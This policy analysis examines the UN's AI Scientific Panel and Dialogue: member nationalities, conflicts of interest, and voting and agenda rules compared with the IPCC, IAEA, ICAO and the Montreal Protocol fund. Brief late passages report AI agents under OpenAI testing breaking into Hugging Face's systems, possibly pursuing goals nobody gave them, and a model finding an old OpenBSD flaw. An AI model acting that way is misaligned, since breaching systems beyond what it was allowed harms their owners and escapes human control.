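The figure could be as low as six or as high as ten. A strict count of employees would exclude Palmer, whom Associated Press describes as retired. Three more members might belong in the table. Maximilian Nickel works for Meta and Bilal Mateen for the health organisation PATH, both without a stated location, and Ressa has posts at the news site Rappler in the Philippines and at Columbia University in New York. China has two members by nationality but only one by this method, Jian Wang of Zhejiang Lab, because Haitao Song's biography names no employer or place of work. Associated Press gives Song a post in Shanghai, so China's true figure is probably two.

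A similar gap appears for Africa. Eight members are nationals of African countries, but only three clearly have their main post on the continent, in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda. Four work in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States, and the eighth member's biography names her company but not its location.

These numbers do not show that the United States controls seven votes. Its government voted against the whole Panel, and it would be odd to treat Heidari as a spokeswoman for the US or Iranian government. The numbers also do not show that members who moved abroad have lost touch with home. Bissyandé, the member from Burkina Faso, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Ouagadougou. Ressa told the Assembly that many members, like her, live in one country but move between several.

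The numbers show that nationality, which the rules limit, is a poor measure of what members are exposed to every day. People who work in the same country apply to the same funders, attend many of the same conferences and see AI used in the same hospitals and schools. They may also be vulnerable to pressure from the same government, which can use research grants to influence universities and visas to influence foreign staff. A Chinese official could reasonably ask about this. An American official could reasonably object that the United States has only two nationals among the 40 members despite doing so much of the world's AI research.

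A strict limit by country of employment would make it harder for countries with few research posts to have their nationals on the Panel. Saint Kitts and Nevis has few such posts in computer science, and Ottley, its only national on the Panel, works in Missouri. If she had counted as American, she would have competed with every AI researcher in the United States for two places, and the Caribbean would probably have had nobody. It seems better to keep the limit on nationality, publish the counts by both nationality and country of employment, and consider country of employment, among other factors, when balancing the list.

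### The Russian member and "personal capacity"

Andrei Neznamov is the Panel's hardest case. The UN's page lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in which the Russian state holds a majority. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. According to ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020), he co-wrote the country's national AI strategy. Ukraine's reservations about him concerned "a potential conflict of interest", as the official United Nations account of the meeting records. (In that account Ukraine has him managing the bank itself, which overstates his role.)

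Members promise to serve in a personal capacity, so Neznamov is not allowed to take instructions from Moscow or Sberbank. But the promise does not change who pays his salary, and a negative finding about Russian AI policy might also be a criticism of his own work. Both could affect his judgement without anyone giving him an order. He might also find it risky to sign a statement that his government disliked.

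His background is also valuable, because someone who helped write a national strategy knows things about Russian policy that an outside academic would struggle to learn. In 2020 he chaired a consultation group for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that Russia then belonged to, so European institutions had once been willing to work with him on AI regulation.

Several other members also have ties to governments, which complicates Ukraine's argument. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The resolution excludes UN employees but not state employees. If the UN had rejected Neznamov for working at a state-owned body, it would have had to reject Lu too to be consistent. It could still have excluded candidates based on their seniority, or on whether they had written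 the policies that the Panel would assess, but the second test might well exclude Matsuo.

Any member's ties can bias their work, so it would be partial to suspect only the Russian. A rule limiting which tasks members take on would work better than one that singles out people. Members could stay out of drafting any passage that assesses a policy they helped to write or an institution that employs them, whichever country it is in. This would reassure Ukraine only if governments could see the relevant interests. The UN General Assembly resolution requires candidates to disclose them and appointed members to keep doing so, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

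### How the climate panel chooses its scientists

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, governments choose the leadership, which then chooses the authors. For AI, the UN combined these two choices.

A bureau of 34 scientists leads the IPCC. Governments nominate and elect its members, with one vote per country and seats reserved for each region. Each of the three working groups has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors for each report, and the bureau members in charge of the relevant working group select them. Under the IPCC's procedures, every chapter team should have at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more.

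This system gives governments more influence over the top posts, and they have used it. In February 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the IPCC's chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson, could be replaced. The following year the US government backed his rival, Rajendra Pachauri of India, who won. The memo alone does not explain the result, because many developing countries had their own reasons to want the first chair from a developing country. But the election was at least open, so everybody could see which governments supported whom, which they cannot do for the choice of the AI Panel's members.

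The IPCC has also become more diverse. In August 2025 it named 664 experts from 111 countries for its seventh round of main reports. Of these, 51% came from developing countries and countries with economies in transition, a category that includes Russia, up from 44% of those selected for the previous round. The AI Panel's mix of nationalities is roughly similar, although the two bodies count differently and 40 people cannot cover as many countries as 664.

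Having a seat does not guarantee influence. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera et al., 2016) traced the careers of the experts who had assessed ways to cut emissions. A disproportionate number had trained at institutions in the United States and Britain, and a small group regularly wrote papers together. Corbera and colleagues doubted that wider geographical participation would bring as many new viewpoints as people hoped. Their study maps training and collaboration, so it cannot show who won the arguments in the drafting meetings.

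For *Climate for women in climate science* (2018), Miriam Gay-Antaki and Diana Liverman surveyed more than 100 women who had been IPCC authors. Many described good experiences, but others felt that colleagues did not listen to them, and they mentioned nationality, race, discipline and weak English as barriers, as well as gender. These are self-reports, and a survey of women cannot show how men from the same countries fared. But it suggests that after experts are selected, the way the group runs its meetings still matters.

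The AI Panel has made some sensible choices about its working groups. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, every member can attend every group's meetings and read its drafts, and the facilitators have no extra say. Ressa, a co-chair, told the Assembly that the "global majority has a very deep voice" in the discussions. She was describing her own Panel, so a comparison of who drafted and who changed each section would be better evidence.

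### Do quotas cost expertise?

The argument against quotas starts from the fact that only a few companies and universities, most of them in the United States and China, have experience with the most capable models. If the third-best applicant on testing such models was an American, the limit on members of one nationality might have kept her out in favour of someone who had only read about the tests. If the panel then misread the technical evidence, it would misinform every country, including those the quota was meant to help.

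Excluding some American experts does weaken the Panel, but mainly in a few specialisms. The Panel synthesises research on AI's effects on schools, farms, courts and labour markets as well as on the models themselves, and American laboratories have no special advantage in knowing how a chatbot performs in a Ugandan clinic. The Panel can also informally ask an excluded American expert to check a chapter, though she would have less influence than a member over which questions it covered.

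Defenders of quotas reply that a panel with no experts from a region will miss evidence from there. A researcher who works on African languages, for example, is more likely to know about unpublished test results and small local journals. Ressa said the members had given significant attention to languages in their preliminary report. Forty experts from rich countries might have done the same, since the problem is well known, but they would have had less evidence to draw on.

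However, members can only cite studies that exist. In 2021, Max Callaghan and colleagues used machine learning to map about 100,000 studies of climate impacts and found that robust evidence was about twice as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones. If AI research has a similar gap, adding a member from a neglected region will help the Panel notice it, but filling it will require funding for research in those regions.

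The EU has tried to balance nationality and expertise on its own scientific panel, which advises on enforcing the EU's AI law. The panel has up to 60 experts, appointed in June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's call for candidates (2025) promised each participating country one to three places, provided that it had a qualified candidate and the panel as a whole still covered the necessary fields. The UN cannot guarantee every country a place, because it has 193 members and its Panel has 40 seats. But it could adopt the EU's condition on expertise by naming the fields the Panel must cover before it balances nationalities. A shortage of specialists in model testing, for example, would then be visible before the Assembly votes. The current members' terms end in February 2029, which leaves time to write this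 into the next call if the Panel continues after its review.

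## Seats and votes for states: rules that stop one bloc from deciding alone

The Panel's members do not vote on behalf of governments, because the Panel only assesses evidence. A body with oversight powers, however, would need someone to set its budget, appoint its head and decide what to do when a laboratory refused to admit inspectors. International organisations usually give these jobs to a board of states. A bloc that controlled the board could delay inspections of its own companies or speed up inspections of a rival's. Before joining, other governments would therefore want to know whether any bloc would have enough votes to control the board.

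### One state, one vote

In the General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India. This stops a few large states from dictating to everyone else, but it also lets a big enough group of small states outvote the large ones. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly decides important questions by two-thirds of the members present and voting, which is 129 votes if all 193 take part. If all 134 members of the G77 and China voted together, they could pass a resolution that the other 59 states opposed. Blocking a resolution would take 65 votes, which is more than those 59 states have but fewer than half the members of the G77 and China.

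States that abstain or stay away don't count toward the total, so fewer votes are often needed to reach the threshold. Only 119 states voted for or against the Panel's members in February 2026, so 80 votes would have made two-thirds.

The bloc's members do not always vote together. Paraguay and Tunisia did not vote with the rest in that same vote. China, which builds some of the world's best AI models, also has different interests from a country that can only buy them. But an American or Japanese official would not want to rely on these disagreements. A bloc that never needs votes from other states has little reason to answer their objections, even though winning a vote is not in itself capture.

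### Reserved seats at the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. All its members meet once a year in a General Conference, where each has one vote, but a 35-seat Board of Governors runs the agency. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. There are currently 13 designated members. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with fixed numbers for each region, such as five for Latin America and four for Africa. An elected member cannot be elected for two terms in a row, but the Board can designate the same advanced states every year.

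Each member of the Board has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, which is 18 votes when all 35 members vote. The 13 designated members therefore cannot pass anything without at least five elected ones. The 22 elected members could outvote the designated ones on most questions, but not on the budget, which needs a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes. The designated members could also block every decision by all staying away, because the Board needs 24 members for a quorum.

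This design guards against both poorer states taking control of a technology they do not have and nuclear powers running the agency among themselves. Many governments have thought it guards better against the first. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the argument through seventy years of records. In 1956 India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation". In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies, and proposed giving a third of the seats each to socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Since 2015 Iran has objected to the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of the advanced states. Mayhew studies the dispute over seats, so these complaints concern who sits on the Board and are not evidence that its decisions were biased.

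An unwritten promise of extra seats does not stop a majority from holding a region to its guaranteed minimum. The Statute at first treated Africa and the Middle East as a single region and guaranteed it only one of the ten elected seats, leaving three seats open to any region. Several governments believed they had an informal agreement that Africa and the Middle East would get one of those three, but in 1957 the General Conference elected Egypt and rejected Morocco. In 1961 the Conference approved extra seats for the region but, at the same session, again failed to elect an African country. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership".

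### How consensus kept the Board from growing

A body that works by consensus adopts a decision only if no member formally objects. This gives every state a veto, which is the strongest protection against a hostile majority but also lets any state that prefers the status quo block change.

The IAEA tried both methods on the same question. In 1969 and 1970 its members argued about enlarging the Board through five Board meetings and four meetings of a special committee without reaching consensus. They then voted, and a proposal with Western backing won by 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions. The Board grew from 25 seats to 34. (China's designated seat later made it 35.)

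In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats on the Board. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23%, but only 15% of the Board. This time governments kept looking for consensus. The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would be efficient, and others feared that every region would ask for more. The sponsors cut their request to two seats, but that failed too. Each year the General Conference asked for further consultations. By 1982 the Board's chair had concluded that no formula could win general support, and governments did not agree until 1999.

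The Statute allowed a two-thirds vote throughout, as Senegal hinted in 1978 when it reminded the Conference how the previous enlargement had passed. But the sponsors may not have had enough votes, since Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had 41 members between them and two-thirds of 109 is 73. Consensus was therefore probably not the only cause of the deadlock, though it spared opponents from defeating the proposal openly.

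Even the 1999 agreement has not taken effect. It would enlarge the Board to 43 seats once two-thirds of the agency's members accept it and both the Board and the General Conference approve a list assigning every state to a region. The list needs 90% of the votes in each body, so four votes against would defeat it on a full Board. Arab states had insisted on safeguards because they did not want the list to place Israel in their region. As Mayhew notes, the number of acceptances required also rises as states join. It rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, but only 68 states had accepted by then. Twelve states belong to no region and cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan was one of them for about thirty years, until the Far East group let it in after the 2025 conference.

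### Elected seats at the aviation agency

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air transport, also makes room for the states that matter most to its work. Unlike the IAEA, it makes them win an election. Under its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, the Assembly of all member states chooses a Council for three years. The election rules that ICAO publishes divide the vote into three parts:

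- states of chief importance in air transport
- other states that contribute most to facilities for air navigation, such as airports and radio beacons
- states whose election ensures that every major region has a place

Every ballot is secret, and a state needs votes from a majority of the participating states to win. Aviationline's *ICAO Assembly elects new Council Member States* reports that in September 2025 the Assembly elected ten states in the first part, including China and the United States, and twelve in the second. The Council now has 40 seats, so those 22 states have a majority if they all agree. But they are not a natural bloc, because the second group includes India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland.

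Elections allow members to punish a major power. Ryan's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* reports that Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and in 2025 received 87 of the 93 votes it needed to return. To unseat Russia at the IAEA, its opponents would have to persuade the outgoing Board that Russia was not one of the ten most advanced nuclear states. ICAO's rule seems fairer to the other members, but a powerful state that loses its seat also loses a reason to cooperate. Russia's transport ministry said the result damaged ICAO's authority.

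ICAO has found it easier than the IAEA to add seats. Its members agreed in 2016 to expand its Council from 36 seats to 40, and the change took effect on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it, according to ATCNews' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026). allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reported that the four seats went to Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia that November. Ten years is slow, but ICAO needed 128 ratifications throughout, while the number the IAEA needed kept changing. ICAO's members also did not have to agree on a list of regions first.

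The Council's record is worse when it has to judge disputes between states. Kułaga, in *The Specificity of Settling of Aviation Disputes by the Council*, counted seven complaints by 2019, none of which reached a decision on the merits. States filed three more between 2022 and 2024. Scholars disagree about how impartial the Council has to be in these cases. Some want the safeguards of a court, as *Fair Enough?*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, explains, while others reply that the Council is a political body that only sometimes acts like a court.

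A sensible rule against bias makes deadlock more likely in the Council. A member cannot vote on a dispute to which it is a party, but a decision still needs a majority of the whole Council, which is now 21 votes. If 20 members were parties, the other 20 could all agree and still be one vote short. This is a real possibility in a case like Russia's complaint against 37 states over airspace restrictions and sanctions.

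### Weighted votes and double majorities

Some organisations give certain states more votes than others. At the IMF, a country's votes depend mainly on its quota, which works rather like a shareholding. The most important decisions, such as changing the quotas, need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 17%, can block them alone. Weighted votes protect creditors, because borrowers could otherwise use a majority to lend themselves the creditors' money. The disadvantage is that a country with 0.1% of the votes has little influence.

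A double majority protects both sides without giving any country extra votes. The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as the Montreal Protocol requires. Its Executive Committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. Each group picks its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. Under the committee's terms of reference, in the UN Environment Programme's *Annex X*, members try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all 14 members vote, that means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group.

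| Developed countries in favour | Developing countries in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails: no majority of developing countries |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails: no majority of developed countries |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails: short of two-thirds |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Fails: short of two-thirds |

Four members of either group can block a decision, and so can any five members across the two groups. But they have to vote against it rather than abstain, because the rule counts only members "present and voting". If four developed countries abstained, the other three could pass a decision with the seven developing countries.

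In *Executive Committee*, UNEP states that this voting rule ensures that "neither donors nor recipients dominate" the Fund. The arithmetic supports this for formal votes. But the rule also lets each group block the other indefinitely, so it works best where both sides lose something if nothing happens, as they do here because donors want the chemicals gone and recipients want the money.

In the General Assembly, a similar rule would end the numerical advantage of the G77 and China. Even if all 134 of the group's members voted in favour, they would still need votes from 30 of the other 59 states. Those 59 states would need 70 votes from the G77 and China to reach two-thirds.

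### Stone's theory of informal control

Voting rules matter less if states reach agreement before anyone votes. Stone (2013) points out in *Informal governance in international organizations* that many international organisations never vote, or are almost always unanimous. A powerful government can lobby the organisation's head or influence the agenda, and it usually has better information and easier access to key staff than a small one.

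Stone explains this as one half of a bargain that states rarely spell out. A powerful state has good alternatives to the organisation, such as acting alone, so nobody believes it would obey a rule that badly hurt its interests. The weaker members therefore let it take temporary control when it cares a great deal about the outcome. In return, they get a larger share of the formal votes than their power would otherwise win them. If the powerful state interferes too often, membership stops being worthwhile for the others, but if interfering becomes too difficult, the powerful state may leave.

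Stone's main evidence in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) comes from the IMF's archives, interviews with its staff and directors, and its records of which loan conditions it had waived or changed. He predicted that the United States would interfere to obtain exceptions to the rules, but only for countries important to it and only when they urgently needed money. He tested this statistically and through case studies of five financial crises, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001. He concluded that formal rules govern the IMF in ordinary times, but that the leading state uses informal power to take control when the stakes are high. He attributed this partly to the IMF's weak Executive Board and strong management, which give Washington a back channel. This fits his earlier finding that the IMF was more lenient towards countries with powerful patrons.

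Other scholars accept that informal influence matters but dispute whom it serves. Stone summarises several of their replies. Kleine argued that EU governments depart from the formal voting rules mainly to help one another with difficult politics at home, rather than because the strongest states insist. Chwieroth found that IMF staff had their own informal practices. Morrison found that the World Bank favoured developing countries on its board less after reforms, although the United States and other leading donors had used informal influence to secure those reforms. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that these organisations are not simply puppets of great powers, and that their rules can help to balance power when it shifts between states.

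The IMF is also unusual because one state dominates it. AI has at least two leading powers, and neither would want the other to have a back channel. Stone expects that once several countries can manipulate an organisation, they will be unable to cooperate closely unless they make it more transparent and bind it more tightly by law. If he is right, rivalry between the United States and China could make strict rules for an AI body more attractive to both, provided they want the body to exist.

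### What each design would mean for an AI oversight board

People have proposed versions of both the nuclear and the aviation model for AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for something like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful AI projects. The same year, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an organisation, based partly on ICAO, that would certify whether countries regulate AI to an international standard. Guterres's list from Barbados doesn't mention a governing board, so we have to infer how one would behave from how older bodies have behaved.

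An AI board that gave each state one vote, as the General Assembly does, would probably have the widest support but the least cooperation from the countries with the main laboratories. If the board instead decided purely by consensus, the United States and China could safely join, since either could veto a finding against its own companies. But small states would gain little, because the board could act only on problems that every member was willing to acknowledge.

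Reserved seats would help keep the advanced countries involved, but someone would have to decide which countries are advanced. In 1995 the IAEA set up a group to develop criteria for this in nuclear technology, but its members could not agree on how much weight to give each criterion. Agreeing on criteria for AI would be harder, because a country might have huge data centres but no leading developer, or excellent safety researchers but little computing power. The ranking could also change within a year, so the criteria would need to be public and the board would need to reapply them at each election. Weighting votes by computing power would avoid the argument about seats, but would probably leave one or two countries in control.

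A double majority looks like the best starting point, with decisions needing a majority both among the countries that develop the most capable AI and among the rest. With seven seats in each group, as in the Multilateral Fund, no country could block a decision alone. The Montreal Protocol separates developing countries from developed ones and counts China as developing. If an AI board used the same division, China could lead one group and the United States the other, and each might find the three allies it needed to block whatever it disliked. Grouping countries by AI capability would put the two rivals in the same group, where neither could speak for all the members.

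Any rule that makes it hard for one bloc to act also makes it hard for the board to act, which could be dangerous if a model were causing harm. The board could therefore require a double majority to adopt standards and budgets but let urgent inspections go ahead unless majorities in both groups vote to stop them. A government protecting its own company would then need support from its rivals, not just a few allies, to block an inspection.

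## Who sets the agenda: mandate, questions, timing and staff

Voting rules affect only the questions that come to a vote. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by who won open disputes. They argued that a group also has power if it can stop a dispute from starting, by confining discussion to matters that do not threaten it. In one of their examples, a professor resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear seeming disloyal, expect no support, or assume that a committee would bury his proposal. Because he never objects, the minutes would not record a conflict or show that anyone had lost.

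Critics replied that anyone can claim to see hidden power behind a silence. This objection is fair, but it has less force for the UN's AI bodies, where much of the control over the agenda is set out in writing. This control also matters more for a scientific panel than for most committees, because experts will notice and can object if a bloc tries to change a finding they wrote, but they have no finding to defend if nobody asks the question.

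The Panel sets part of its own agenda. The General Assembly decided what is outside the Panel's scope and when the annual report is due, the members choose their questions within those limits, and UN officials choose the staff who help the members. A week after the Panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it was unclear whether the Panel sets its own agenda.

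### What the Assembly decided in advance

The preamble of Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from both bodies, and at the June briefing India asked for "strict adherence" to the agreed mandate.

In practice, the Panel decides which risks to cover according to who is using the technology. The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an AI model finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and how criminals could use such abilities. It also lists non-state groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons as a gap in the evidence. But it leaves out the same risks where they "concern military domain". A health minister can therefore learn from the Panel what scientists know about AI helping terrorists make a pathogen, but not about AI helping an army do so, although the science is largely the same.

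The exclusion is defensible because governments already discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum in Geneva, and they would probably not have created the Panel without a vote if it could assess their armies. But military and civilian questions may be hard to separate. In September 2026 the Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the UN's usual term for joint action by states against threats to peace. A government that disliked a future finding could try to have it ruled out as military, without having to show that it was wrong.

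For the Dialogue, the UN General Assembly listed seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The resolution's list of topics follows the word "including", so the Dialogue can discuss others, but a government does not have to justify raising a listed one. The list does not name the environment or the concentration of the AI industry in a few companies, though a determined delegation could raise concentration as an economic effect. The resolution also makes it the purpose of the whole Dialogue to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. This favours the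 priorities of developing countries before anyone has chosen a theme.

### The Dialogue's co-chairs

Two co-chairs identify the main topics of each Dialogue. The President of the General Assembly appoints them, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. According to UN Transcripts, El Salvador, a co-chair of the first Dialogue, told the Assembly in June that the discussions would cover AI's opportunities and implications, the gaps between countries, safe and reliable systems, and human rights. Open models, which China and others care about, would have had to fit under one of these topics.

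The pairing stops either rich or poor countries from choosing the themes alone. It does nothing about the rivalry between the United States and China, since both co-chairs could come from countries close to one of them. Nor does the resolution provide for what happens if the co-chairs disagree, or require them to explain why they left a topic out. (The Panel's own co-chairs must also come from one developed and one developing country, but there the members elect them.)

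The choice of themes matters beyond the two-day meeting because the co-chairs' summaries will feed into the talks between governments before the 2027 review. Oweke points out in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that the review could lead to work on a treaty. A theme missing from both summaries could still come up in those talks, but its supporters would have nothing in the summaries to build on.

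### How the Panel chose its questions

At the Panel's first meeting, Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, told the members that they would set their own priorities and form working groups. Bengio later explained to the Assembly that the members as a whole picked seven themes, looking for those most pressing for policy:

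1. the science of AI and where it is heading
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. economic effects
4. security, systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

The members then chose their own groups, and no government took part. This is a sensible way to use 40 specialists, but it makes each subject depend on members who care enough to volunteer for it.

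The members assigned the environment to the same group as cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI, which probably mattered too. In the resulting chapter, one of six key points is about the environment, and the only case study is about hacking. Nepal had asked in June for AI's environmental footprint to be a "core governance priority", and the United Arab Emirates had asked about water and energy. This could have happened without anyone wanting to play the subject down, because a group with limited space and a frightening new development to explain will write about that development.

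At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members also set up a smaller group to make urgent editorial decisions. It had at least one volunteer from each working group and met weekly, and any member could attend. Open meetings help protect members against a clique, but they do less for those who cannot spare another evening a week for unpaid work. Near a deadline, the members who attend will have the most say over what to cut.

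The Panel has the most freedom in its thematic briefs. In June the EU suggested nine subjects, including education, labour markets, cybersecurity and AI's contribution to development. In July the Panel named some of its own, such as the environment, child safety, and whether governance instruments work. Its first brief, published on 21 September 2026, was on a subject from neither list. It assessed how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members released an unedited advance version as world leaders gathered in New York. They chose an awkward subject and a time when governments would notice it, which is the best evidence so far that they control part of their agenda.

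The drawback of this freedom is that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Oweke points out. A brief written within weeks of an incident also depends on whatever the companies involved have disclosed by then.

It is less clear how far governments can add to the Panel's work. The resolution lets them express views to the co-chairs at up to two meetings a year. The preliminary report goes further, stating that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This is harmless if the tasks must come from the whole Assembly, but if any bloc can commission a brief, a well-organised one could keep the 40 part-time experts busy with its favourite subjects and leave them no time for others. The Panel could prevent this by publishing every request, with its reasons for accepting or refusing it.

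### Deadlines and the climate panel's timetable

The Panel cannot choose when to publish its annual report, because it must present the report at the Dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue alongside a UN AI summit in Geneva in July 2026 and a UN science and technology forum in New York in May 2027. The first report was therefore due by July 2026. The next is due by May 2027, about ten months after the first, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

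The members had four months from their opening meeting to produce the first report. Ressa told the Assembly that they had "roughly a month to argue this all out". The Panel acknowledges that the report covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. A panel short of time also has to rely on existing work. Ressa said that the members had drawn on the *International AI Safety Report* for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. That report is a respectable source, but its questions were chosen for a different purpose, and no equally convenient survey of AI's benefits in poor countries seems to have been available.

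At the IPCC, governments control the questions and the dates. Experts nominated by governments and observer organisations meet to draft an outline of each report, with chapter titles and topics for each chapter. The authors start writing only after all the member governments have negotiated the outline and approved it by consensus. A government that has agreed to a chapter on the cost of cutting emissions, for example, will find it harder to complain later that the subject was biased or irrelevant. But the same procedure lets a few governments weaken a question before the authors try to answer it.

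Governments have found it easier to agree on the questions for the IPCC's current round of reports than on the timetable. Under the Paris Agreement, countries take stock of their progress on climate change every five years, and the next stocktake ends in late 2028. The EU and many small island states wanted the IPCC's three main reports finished by mid-2028 so that negotiators could use them. Countries including India, China and Saudi Arabia objected that this would give scientists and officials in developing countries too little time to contribute and to review drafts.

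In Sofia in the summer of 2024, governments failed to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's three reports. In Hangzhou in early 2025, they approved the outlines of all three but still not the timetable. They met in Lima that October and again did not agree, by which time the IPCC had named its 664 authors.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. Rushed reviews favour countries with large research ministries, which can assign a dozen people to review a draft. But a report published after the stocktake cannot inform it, so a country that expects unwelcome findings can benefit from delay without disputing them. The public arguments do not show which motive mattered more.

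The UN's AI bodies have avoided this fight because the Assembly fixed the schedule. A bloc that feared the next report could postpone it only through a new Assembly decision. The fixed schedule seems worth the loss of time, provided the Panel is willing to leave a subject for a later brief when the evidence is not ready.

### Equal attention to opportunities and risks

In June, India asked for equal attention to benefits and risks, and Morocco wanted the Panel to also cover how AI helps development. The Panel later promised balance, but defined it as evaluating the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". A report could meet that definition and still spend most of its pages on risks.

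The preliminary report does lean that way. Only one of the eight headings in its main chapter on the evidence is chiefly about making AI useful, but other parts of the report are more positive. The working group on health, education and farming concluded that AI built for specific tasks already delivers measurable gains, and the report describes the screening of more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness.

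India's request would work best if the Panel searched equally hard for evidence of benefits and of harms in every domain, then reported whatever it found. Giving benefits and harms the same number of pages would make a weak claim look as well supported as a strong one. Setting the balance by the existing evidence would not be neutral either. Poorer countries are missing from much of that evidence, and there is little on the worst risks because the harm has not happened yet.

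### Does the definition of AI leave out its makers?

Some critics think the Panel's framing matters more than its choice of subjects. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

| Definition | Whose objectives? | Is AI "designed"? |
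|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | No mention |
| EU AI law, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| The Panel, 2026 | No mention | No mention |

The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI look like something nobody built, and that governments may also overlook who builds AI when they write their policies. He connects the wording to Bengio's warnings about AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect. He also objects that the case studies use language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits.

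Salvaggio is right that the definition leaves out developers and objectives. He is less convincing about the rest of the report, although he acknowledges one passage that traces harm to design and deployment decisions. The preliminary report also attributes many decisions about training data, safeguards and release to private firms, and criticizes the fact that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. He is only partly right about the case studies. One describes a trial in Türkiye in which a language-model tutor that gave hints raised students' practice scores by 127%, while students who had used an unrestricted chatbot did worse when tested later.

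The Panel's best defence is that a definition only has to identify AI. The EU's law, for example, defines an AI system in one place and the companies responsible for it in another. There is also a scientific reason to drop "human-defined objectives". The Panel's concern in the Hugging Face case was that training can lead agents to adopt goals nobody gave them, and the OECD's 2019 wording would describe such agents poorly. The language of "experience" doesn't show Bengio's influence either, because the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined machine learning in those terms in a 1997 textbook.

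Even so, the next report could easily answer Salvaggio's complaint by adding that people and companies build these systems, choose the training methods and decide when to release them. This would be true even of an agent with unintended goals.

### Does the Panel take adoption for granted?

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, makes the broader criticism that the UN asks how every country can adopt AI but never whether it should. He thinks this undermines the Panel's concern about a few firms having too much power. For instance, a country might build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

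The report partly supports McNeil's view. It lists "resistance to change" as an obstacle to adoption, alongside cost and uncertainty, although a hospital that refuses an untested system may be right to do so. Its list of evidence gaps omits the question of whether some countries would do better to adopt AI slowly. But the report does not recommend AI everywhere. It warns that making AI available without skills and institutions has sometimes been harmful, and that systems are not ready for high-stakes use in languages nobody has tested them in. It also makes McNeil's point about dependence, as he acknowledges.

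McNeil gets one detail wrong by describing a global AI fund as the Panel's proposed response. The Panel's report credits the idea to the Secretary-General and adds only that it "may help". McNeil also faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over AI, though its mandate does not allow it to recommend them.

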